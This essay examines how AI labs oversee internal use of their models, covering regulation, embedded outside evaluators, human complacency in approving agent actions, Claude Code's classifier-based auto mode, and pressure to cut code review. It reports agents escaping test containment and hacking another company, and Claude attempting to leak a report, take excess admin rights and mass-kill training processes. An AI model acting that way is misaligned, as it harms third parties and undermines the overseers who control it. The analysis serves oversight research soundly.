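In the United States, a company that wants to test a new drug on people must send its plans and evidence to the Food and Drug Administration and wait 30 days, during which the agency can put the trial on hold. An ethics board must also approve the trial. The first trial usually involves 20 to 80 people, and later ones several hundred and then up to several thousand. These rules also apply if the company gives the drug to its own employees. Likewise, an aircraft manufacturer needs an experimental certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly its own prototype, and the certificate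 limits where the prototype may fly.

An AI lab, by contrast, needs no outside permission to give a new model to its staff. Colleagues of the people who built the model ran Anthropic's first check, which took one day, compared with 30 days for the FDA's.

Outside approval isn't always fully independent. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, an arrangement that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019. A lab could also argue that a drug trial endangers volunteers, while a careless coding agent mostly damages the lab's own property, which the lab has strong reason to protect.

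The lab's argument fails if the damage spreads to others. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the finished model could not have caught incidents of this kind, because the incidents arose much earlier in development. A check between training and staff use would also have come too late. To prevent the hack, an outside regulator would have had to examine how the lab contained its tests, much as the FAA restricts where a prototype flies.

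### Internal use in the law

California's SB 53 imposes the clearest duties to report on internal use. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The framework must cover how they review risks when deciding to release a model or "use it extensively internally", and the risk that a model in internal use gets around oversight. Developers must also send the state confidential summaries about internal use, either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they set.

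They also have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. This can include a model deceiving its developer to get past controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The damage Mythos caused when it took down everyone's evaluation jobs was almost certainly too small to qualify.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's approach but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. Both laws require a lab to describe the checks a model must pass before staff may use it, but let the lab decide how strict those checks are. A lab can be penalized for misrepresenting them.

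The European Union's AI Act mostly imposes duties on developers when they place a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that. A non-binding recital adds that a developer has not placed a model on the market if it uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Whether a lab's coding agents fit that description is debatable, since they help build what the lab sells. Once a model with "systemic risk" is on the market, its developer must also assess risks from its development. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models details these duties, and its signatories write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. Because the report is due when the model goes on the market, it can arrive months after staff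 started using the model.

Audits are rarer, though Illinois SB 315 requires them annually from 2028. An auditor could check whether a lab held the review it promised, which a published framework can't show. But an annual audit might come many months after the decision to let staff use a model, and by then the lab may have replaced that model twice. The EU code also calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases, mainly in connection with putting a model on the market.

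None of these laws requires a lab to obtain permission before its staff use a model. New York came closest to a hard limit. Its legislature passed a bill in 2025 that would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's amendments removed the ban. Even with the ban, the developer would have been the first to judge whether the risk was unreasonable.

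A court can still impose limits after something has gone wrong. On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and asked a judge to order the company to change how it works. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), he sued under state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. The complaint cites OpenAI's report to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major lab had identified. No court has ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins, a judge might set conditions on testing that no legislature has set, but they would apply only to OpenAI.

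### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match him. On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

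Outsiders had already learned something about how labs use their models internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI shared non-public information with METR for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and METR recommended that the whole industry adopt periodic outside assessments of the risks of internal use. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit work on site for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered much less reliable than human researchers.

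Anthropic was the first to act on its pledge, announcing on October 15 that it had started giving METR "employee-like access". NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated news report, gives the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticize in public without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

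The first big result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5. It studies the company's pace of development, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, for commercial reasons. METR had negotiated the right to disclose this, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but not whether it would change their minds. The assessment could help them judge how dangerous it would be to hand research to a model, but it doesn't test whether the model should have the access it already has.

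In September, before choosing its outside safety assessors, OpenAI published four areas for them to test and seven principles for them to work by. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before publication. OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks bear more directly on whether a model should have access. METR is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far. Transluce has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire, which specializes in interpretability, will monitor training runs, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

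The remaining assessor, Apollo Research, has the task most relevant to internal use. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the project. Six Apollo staff are to spend four months inside OpenAI and investigate, among other things, whether models have tried to subvert their controls during internal deployment. If OpenAI gives them good enough records, this would be the closest thing yet to an independent check on a model's track record.

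The assessors have much less access than an employee, though. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that they have narrow scopes and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Under Apollo's interview rules, reported in the same article, if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

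The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the program in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) because OpenAI chose credible assessors without being forced to. He thinks the program plausibly meets the White House accord but not Altman's promise of September 12. The most important limit may be in Apollo's terms, which he quotes. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

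These agreements govern what the assessors can examine and publish, but the labs still decide when staff get a new model. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI's staff may well be using a different model by then.

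## How familiarity turns step-by-step approval into standing permission

Once a lab gives its staff a new model, individual engineers decide much of what it may do, usually while doing other work. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can ask for permission before each sensitive action, which is step-by-step approval. Under automatic approval it acts without asking, though another program may check the action first. The engineer with the slow training job began with step-by-step approval, requiring her agent to message her before every restart. After a while she dropped that rule without needing a committee's agreement.

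If she did so because the restarts had gone well, she behaved as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. She might instead have done so because the messages kept arriving during dinner. Her settings would look the same either way, so it's hard to tell from usage records alone whether an agent has earned its authority.

### Trust, reliance and attention

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a machine or person will help you reach your goals when you are uncertain and have something to lose. Reliance is whether you actually use the machine. A busy operator may leave a machine off even though she trusts it, because turning it on takes too much effort. Presumably she may also rely on a machine she only half trusts because she has no time to do the job herself. Counts of approvals therefore measure reliance rather than trust.

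Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, while too much is overtrust and too little is distrust. Lee and See also consider how closely trust follows differences in ability, and whether it applies to particular functions or to the whole machine. An engineer whose trust met all these standards would let her agent restart a test job on eight chips without asking, but would still want a message before it touched the live job. She would also reconsider her trust when the lab replaced the model.

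In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley call overreliance on machines "misuse", which can lead people to monitor them badly. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew didn't step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People also rely on machines too little. Operators at some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

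Attention fades when a machine is usually right because checking its work takes time and rarely finds a problem. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and that reading a command properly takes ten seconds. An engineer would have to read for nearly three hours to find one dangerous command. That is too long if the command would only have caused an hour of repairs, but worthwhile if it would have deleted a month of training, and she can't know in advance which kind is coming. Until a dangerous command arrives, nothing corrects her for not reading, because safe commands turn out equally well whether or not she reads them.

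In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey review the experiments on this and conclude that people become complacent when other tasks compete with the machine for their attention. This happens to experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't overcome it. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, the tendency to go along with an imperfect decision aid. These findings are a reason to doubt that experience will make lab staff good supervisors of agents. The experiments are older than coding agents, but an engineer who runs several agents while she writes a document is working under the conditions the review describes.

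### How Claude Code users change with experience

For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic researchers looked for these changes in millions of real interactions from two sources. They could follow Claude Code sessions from beginning to end, but could see only single actions in Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents on Claude. To protect privacy, they had Claude classify the interactions and didn't read the underlying records themselves.

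| What Anthropic measured | Earlier, or with less experience | Later, or with more experience | Whose sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | about 20% | over 40% | users with fewer than 50 sessions, then with 750 |
| Turns that the person interrupts | 5% | about 9% | users with about 10 sessions, then more experienced users |
| Length of the longest runs | under 25 minutes | over 45 minutes | all interactive users, October 2025 to January 2026 |
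| Human interventions per session | 5.4 | 3.3 | Anthropic staff, August to December 2025 |

A turn here lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted. The figure for the longest runs is the 99.9th percentile, so only one turn in 1,000 lasted longer. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest runs became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the mix of users, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

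Experience may not explain all of the rise in automatic approval. Claude Code asked for approval of every action unless the user changed the setting, so some of the increase may come from people finding the setting and choosing what they would have wanted all along. The heavy users are also unusual. Anthropic counted only users who had signed up after September 19, 2025, and it published in mid-February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Many users in the group with fewer than 50 sessions will never use the tool that much. People who take to an agent so quickly may have been more willing to let it act without approval from the start, in which case experience explains less of the gap between the groups.

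### Better-aimed supervision or habit

Anthropic interprets the figures as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work, watch it, and step in when something goes wrong. They interrupt more often than new users, whereas one would expect them to interrupt less if they had stopped paying attention. Their reasons for interrupting also fit Anthropic's interpretation. The most common, at 32 percent of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 percent came when Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept nearly all of this, since they count monitoring as control.

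The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems, though. Users who approve each step can reject a command at the prompt. Under automatic approval they have to interrupt instead, so some of the increase may be objections they would previously have made at the prompt. Anthropic points out that experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that Claude took about five actions per instruction in a typical session with a novice and about 12 with an expert. Anthropic was rating how well people knew the task, whereas the February figures sort them by how long they had used the tool, so the two don't combine neatly. But if actions per instruction increase about as much with experience of the tool, interruptions fall from about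 1 per 100 actions to about 0.75. The Decoder's news report on the February study, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, took the modest view that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often.

To choose between the two readings, we would need to know what share of the agent's mistakes people catch, which a count of interruptions can't show. Stepping in at the right moment may also be harder than answering a prompt. A NASA presentation on automation argues that people respond poorly to failures when they have lost track of what the machine is doing, and that more automation increases both the benefits when it works and the trouble when it fails. The presenters hope to reduce the trouble by making the automation's workings easier to see. Anthropic likewise recommends that developers give users a trustworthy view of what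 an agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it.

Some of the supervision has moved to Claude itself. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and as tasks got harder, its questions increased faster than people's interruptions did. Asking when unsure helps people who no longer approve every step, but it doesn't prevent mistakes that the agent makes confidently. Anthropic also says that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

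On the API, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude's classifications tended to overstate human involvement. One of Anthropic's explanations is that people can't practically approve each step when there are hundreds, which has little to do with an agent's record. Lee and See observe that trust replaces supervision when direct observation becomes impractical, and here people may be handing over the long jobs first because they can't watch them.

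Anthropic also notes that the longest runs grew smoothly through several model releases. If capability alone drove the trend, each new model should have produced a jump, so Anthropic concludes that users' growing trust was one of the causes. This inference is reasonable, and it supports the claim that authority widens gradually. It gives less support to the claim that agents earn that authority. A user who had been learning what one model could be trusted with would have pulled back a little when the next one arrived and begun learning again. The smooth growth suggests that people carried their trust over to a model they had never used.

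The best evidence for earned trust comes from Anthropic's own staff. While their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, which doesn't look like complacency. However, Claude judged each task's difficulty and success from the session record, which ends before most hidden faults come to light.

### Automatic approval by default

Six months later, Anthropic made much of this drift unnecessary. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced on August 7 that new sessions on its individual and team plans would run in auto mode from August 14. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks actions and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. Claude then looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code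 returns to step-by-step approval. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar setting called Auto-review.

Enterprise customers still had to opt in, so their administrators had time to review the change. Anthropic planned to make auto mode their default within about a month, and said in October that it would email administrators first. Everyone could still switch back, and an administrator could lock the setting for the whole organization or turn auto mode off. Organizations with an administrator could therefore make their own choice, while Anthropic chose for individuals who had never changed the setting.

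For those people the change was sudden. In the February figures, even people with 750 sessions chose full automatic approval less than half the time. From August 14, new users got automatic approval in their first session. The two kinds of approval aren't identical, because auto mode has a built-in check, and a cautious person might well prefer it to an agent that runs without one. But familiarity with Claude played no part in the change.

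Anthropic's case for the change was that step-by-step approval wasn't working. Users approved 97 percent of the prompts. That is weak evidence alone, since most commands are safe and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. It is stronger evidence when compared with how users responded to plans. When Claude showed them a plan and asked whether to go ahead, they rejected 39 percent. A plan comes up once, when the person has something to decide, and people evidently read it.

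Many users had also been turning off the prompts themselves, which suggests fatigue. By June 2026 nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. A classifier is stricter than either of these arrangements.

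Auto mode also shifts the need for reliability from Claude to the classifier. Anthropic did not argue that Claude now made so few mistakes that nobody needed to check them. Auto mode was already the default for Anthropic's own staff, and the company gives three examples of what the classifier stopped there. In one, Claude tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control. In the third, a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have torn down training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic let the agent in that session work alone on a cluster because it trusted the classifier, not because the agent had earned that authority.

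This is still a version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since they recommend automatic safeguards of this kind, but the track record that matters is now the classifier's.

### People against the classifier

Anthropic compared the classifier with human reviewers in two ways. For the first, it hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which could never run. The testers refused it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

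The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only 6 that it allowed, so 110 commands got past both. Putting a tester behind the classifier would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. On this evidence, an ordinary user who clicks through prompts adds almost no protection beyond the classifier, and removing the prompts reduces her safety very little.

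Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fifty safe prompts give little reason to relax, because by the 3/*n* bound they rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 17. The testers may have already trusted the agent somewhat from earlier work, but they can't have learned in one session that it was safe. This looks like the fading attention that Parasuraman and Manzey describe. The evidence would be stronger if the timing of each tester's dangerous command had been randomized, and Anthropic doesn't mention whether it was.

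The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer would and less idea of what a normal command looked like there. A developer who knows which folder holds the only copy of her data is more likely to notice when an agent is about to delete it. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual. I would guess that developers do better than 13.6 percent but still far worse than 89 percent, though the experiment can't confirm this.

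The second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant something like deleting rows from a live database, and also graded how clearly the user had asked for it. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action of grade 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of flagged sessions in auto mode.

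These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either kind of session goes wrong. Suppose people ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and 6 in each did serious harm. If the safety system flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent, although the two modes were equally dangerous. Auto mode sessions can run longer, which might give the system more harmless things to flag. The bias could equally run the other way, so that auto mode's advantage is larger than the shares suggest. We can't tell which without the number of sessions in each mode and the number flagged.

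The users had also chosen their own mode. A developer who works on a live database has good reason to keep approving each step, and her sessions are the ones where grade 7 harm is possible, so a comparison of modes also reflects differences in the work. Comparisons of treatments from hospital records have the same problem, because the sickest patients get the strongest drugs and die more often. Anthropic could have avoided this problem by switching the default for a random half of new accounts and comparing the two halves after a month.

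Anthropic sells Claude Code and reports that customers on its business plans who adopted auto mode submitted about 25 percent more code changes than those who didn't, so it gains if people stop approving each step. That doesn't make the numbers wrong. Anthropic published the classifier's misses along with its successes, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company's interest shows more in its choice to compare auto mode with the ordinary habit of clicking through dozens of prompts, which was always likely to do worse.

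A third arrangement, in which the tool asks only about irreversible actions, would have been a stronger alternative. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of actions on its API were irreversible. If the rate were similar in Claude Code, such a tool would interrupt about once in every 100 actions. People who reject 39 percent of plans might well read a prompt that rare. Auto mode partly does this, since Claude may ask the person after the classifier blocks an action, but the person then sees only what the classifier has already caught.

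### Whether lab staff judge their agents better

Lab staff know a great deal about their agents, and critics of the normal-technology view treat this as a reason for staff to delegate sooner. It could also make their trust more accurate. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them (Anthropic 2025). They said they used Claude in about 60 percent of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" only 0 to 20 percent of it. That was the lowest range offered in Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, so people who would delegate nothing gave the same answer as people who would delegate a fifth. Respondents also disagreed about whether full delegation allows for a light check afterwards.

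Even so, people used Claude constantly and kept checking it, which is roughly what calibrated trust in a useful but fallible tool should look like. The sample probably favours enthusiasts, since about half of the respondents answered an open call on Slack and the interviewees were the first 53 to reply. The answers were not anonymous either, so staff had some reason to flatter their employer's product. Because both biases favour Claude, the staff's caution about delegation is more believable.

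Many of them gave Claude work they could easily check or code they would soon throw away, which is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor would recommend. Others handed over what bored them, and one said they were less likely to give Claude a task the more it excited them. Some also used Claude for things they didn't understand. An engineer who admitted to not knowing Linux or Git (the standard tool for tracking changes to code) well said that Claude did "a good job covering" for the gap, which may be right, but an engineer with that gap is badly placed to judge.

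One engineer compared the growth of trust to using Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes, then on half-known ones, and finally on the daily commute, where the engineer would "just trust that it considered all options". The engineer's use of Claude had followed the same path, beginning with code in a language the engineer didn't know. Trust that grows this way begins where the user is least able to check the answer. Mistakes can also take longer to discover with an agent than with Google Maps. A driver finds out within the hour that a route was bad, whereas a researcher might not learn for weeks that an agent had skipped some of the training data.

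Expertise does help in some ways. A security engineer recognized that a solution from Claude was "really smart in the dangerous way" and thought that only someone with experience would have seen it. The June 2026 analysis compared sessions of the same kind and value. Novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15 percent of sessions, and people at intermediate level or above did so in 28 to 33 percent. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached verified success 15 percent of the time and novices 4 percent. Part of this difference may be circular, because Claude rated people's expertise partly by whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Still, most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, and nearly everyone who writes code at a lab is presumably past that point for most of their work.

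So lab staff probably do know better than outsiders which tasks their agents handle badly. But spotting the one bad command in 1,000 late in the afternoon is a different skill, and the older research gives no reason to expect experts to be better at it. Experienced people can misjudge AI tools in other ways too. Anthropic cites a METR study in which experienced developers, working with AI on code they knew very well, overestimated how much it sped them up. Those developers weren't lab staff, and their mistake concerned speed, not safety.

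Staff extend trust sooner. Anthropic compared 200,000 internal sessions from February and August 2025. The longest unbroken chain of actions in a session grew from an average of about 10 to about 21, and people's messages per session fell from 6.2 to 4.1. Interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 over the following months, and by August 2026 auto mode was the default for all Claude Code use inside the company. In a year, Anthropic went from most staff being unwilling to hand over more than a fifth of their work to a default under which nobody has to approve an action. The two are compatible, because an engineer can let an agent act freely and still read its finished code before merging it. But engineers then have to rely on that review for much of the oversight that approval prompts once provided.

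Several employees worried that they would lose the ability to do that reading. Supervising Claude takes coding skill, but people who hand their coding to Claude get less practice, which Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". One respondent worried less about losing the skill itself than about being unable to use AI safely without it. Another sometimes does tasks by hand that Claude could do, to keep in practice. Others were unworried, and one said that lost skills could be regained if needed.

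All of this evidence comes from one lab, Anthropic, and none of it directly measures whether its staff catch more of an agent's mistakes than other people do. Anthropic could test this by showing its own engineers, at random moments in their ordinary work, the same harmless imitation of a dangerous command that it showed the 1,053 testers, and counting how many refuse.

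## How automated AI research raises the cost of human review

Checking finished work takes an engineer about as long as it did before she had agents. She still has to read code before merging it, rerun an experiment whose result looks too good, and decide whether the result is worth building on. As agents speed up the rest of the work, these checks take up a larger share of the total time, so skipping one gives a larger relative speedup. A lab may therefore feel pressure to review less even if its agents have not become more reliable.

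### Amdahl's law

In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a computer architect, made the basic point about computers with many processors. Speeding up one part of a job shortens only that part, so the rest limits the gain. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster it gets, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The denominator is the new time as a share of the old, where 1 − *p* is the unchanged part and *p*/*s* is the part that was sped up.

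Suppose the engineer with the slow training job takes on a larger project, rewriting the program that feeds data to the chips. Without agents, she would need 70 hours to write and test it and 30 hours to review it. Agents make the writing and testing ten times faster, so *p* is 0.7, *s* is 10, and the project goes about 2.7 times as fast. Even with infinitely fast agents, the project would still take 30 hours.

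| | Production | Review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents, full review | 70 hours | 30 hours | 100 hours |
| No agents, short review | 70 hours | 10 hours | 80 hours |
| Agents, full review | 7 hours | 30 hours | 37 hours |
| Agents, short review | 7 hours | 10 hours | 17 hours |

Agents raise review from 30 percent of her time to 81 percent, so cutting review to 10 hours now makes her more than twice as fast, rather than a quarter faster as it would have without agents.

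Whether she should cut the 20 hours of review depends on what they are worth. Suppose the finished project is worth $50,000 to the lab, and those 20 hours would prevent faults costing $20,000 on average. Without agents, the project earns $500 an hour with full review ($50,000 in 100 hours) and $375 an hour with the short review ($30,000 in 80 hours), so she should keep the full review. With agents, it earns about $1,350 an hour with full review and about $1,760 with the short one, so she should cut the 20 hours, even though the code is as faulty as before. Agents raise the cost of faults below which the cut pays off from $10,000 to about $27,000.

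This example counts against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be worth using. The lab does better by controlling its agents less, even though they haven't shown themselves to be more reliable. By the same calculation, careful review would still be worthwhile for a live training job, where one bad restart might waste $5 million. Amdahl's law therefore gives a lab reason to drop checks on work where mistakes cost a moderate amount, but not on everything. The calculation also leaves out harm to people outside the lab, which the engineer has less reason to count.

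The pressure to cut review is weaker if something else is holding the project up. In *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use agents, OpenAI names computing power as another limit on progress, one that may matter more as other limits ease. If the engineer also had to wait 100 hours for experiments to run on the cluster, cutting review would reduce her total time from 137 hours to 117, a speedup of only 17 percent.

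Review can also get faster without getting worse. Tests, summaries and automated reviewers might let a human reviewer find the same faults in 10 hours instead of 30. A lab could shorten review this way without giving up control, but it would need to know how many faults the new method misses.

### Code review at Anthropic

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that human code review had become a new bottleneck as staff pushed more code, which it called a sign of Amdahl's law. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, since lines of code measure quantity, not quality, but reviewers have to read low-quality code too. If an engineer spent one hour a day in 2024 reading colleagues' changes, reading eight times as much code at the same speed would take eight hours.

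How fast she can read depends on how clearly the agent writes. Many Anthropic staff believe that Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly as good by mid-2026, though not all agree. They judge code partly by whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. If they are right, reviewing a change by Claude now takes about as long as reviewing one by a colleague. That helps, but not nearly enough to offset the extra volume.

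In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut a class of errors in Anthropic's API by a factor of 1,000. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. At 15 minutes a fix, reading all of them would take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the code a person read, but a full review wasn't necessary if the fixes were small and easy to reverse.

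Anthropic responded by automating part of the review. Claude now checks proposed changes for bugs, security flaws and other defects before they can merge. Anthropic ran the automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chatbot site.

That is a good reason to add the reviewer but a poor reason to remove people. The bugs behind those incidents had already got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time. Suppose a codebase had 100 bugs, human reviewers caught 90, and the other 10 caused incidents. If Claude caught a third of those 10, Anthropic still wouldn't know how many of the 90 it would find on its own. The test also used code from before the change, and Anthropic describes the bugs as mistakes its engineers had missed. Claude writes most new code, and a reviewer built on the same model may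 miss the same mistakes as the author. The reviewer might therefore do worse on new code than it did on the old.

Anthropic doesn't claim that the automated reviewer has replaced human approval. It expects people to stop writing code and only review it once Claude writes code as well as they do. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will limit how fast the whole company can work.

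### What Claude leads

Claude led 26 percent of research work in August, according to Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of that work staff hand over. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the share rose from 1 percent in March, while Mint dates the start of the rise a month earlier. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 percent of the work. Anthropic found that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured. Full autonomy would mean finding a problem, deciding what to do about it, building and testing a solution, and deploying it without anyone's involvement.

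When Claude collaborates on research, a person directs it closely and can catch mistakes along the way. When Claude leads, that person may not examine the work closely until near the end, when any wrong assumption has already affected everything that followed. The final review therefore has to catch more mistakes just as it becomes the slowest part of the job.

The index can't show whether automated AI research raises the cost of human review. Its ratings are based on documents such as Slack messages, which probably show who requested a piece of work and who accepted it much better than how closely anyone reviewed it. A supervisor who spent a day checking the result could leave the same messages as one who glanced at it.

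Anthropic handles the volume of agent decisions by having software check them first. The agents on its main internal platform made more than a billion decisions in August, and reading them at ten seconds each would take more than 17,000 people a month of full-time work. Mint reports that a separate system goes through the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, which sends about 50 of the most serious to people.

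A small team can read 50 cases a week carefully, which may well be worth more than skimming thousands. But people then see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, and software chooses which one. If the software underrates a case, nobody reads it. The most useful figure for judging this arrangement would be how often people find something serious in a random sample of the transcripts the software passed over.

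### OpenAI's research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up or deploy a system.

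According to the figures published with the announcement, the intern needs a good deal of supervision. Agents' success rates rose between January and July at most levels of difficulty. But over the last six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used a classifier to judge success and dropped tasks whose outcome was uncertain. The remaining tasks were presumably easier to check, so agents may need more help on the dropped ones.

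This is not directly comparable to the 76 percent success rate that Anthropic reported for Claude on its most open-ended tasks in May 2026, because the two companies count success differently. Anthropic counts only sessions in which Claude clearly did the job without needing correction, while OpenAI also counts tasks that a person rescued. The tasks differ too, and both companies used AI to judge the outcomes.

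The interventions suggest that review can help agents as well as slow them down. If an agent succeeds because a researcher corrected it halfway, her time helped produce the result, and cutting that time would lead to more failures. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since it gives the lab a commercial reason to keep people involved. That reason will weaken as agents need less help, and researchers will then be checking mainly to prevent harm.

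Researchers also have less time for each agent. Before June, agents in OpenAI's research organization worked fewer total hours than its people, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 workdays for every human workday. At that ratio, a researcher who spends two hours of an eight-hour day checking has just under five minutes for each hour of agent work. The heaviest users probably have far less, since the top tenth of researchers used more than $7,000 of computing a day at public prices, while the median researcher used more than $600.

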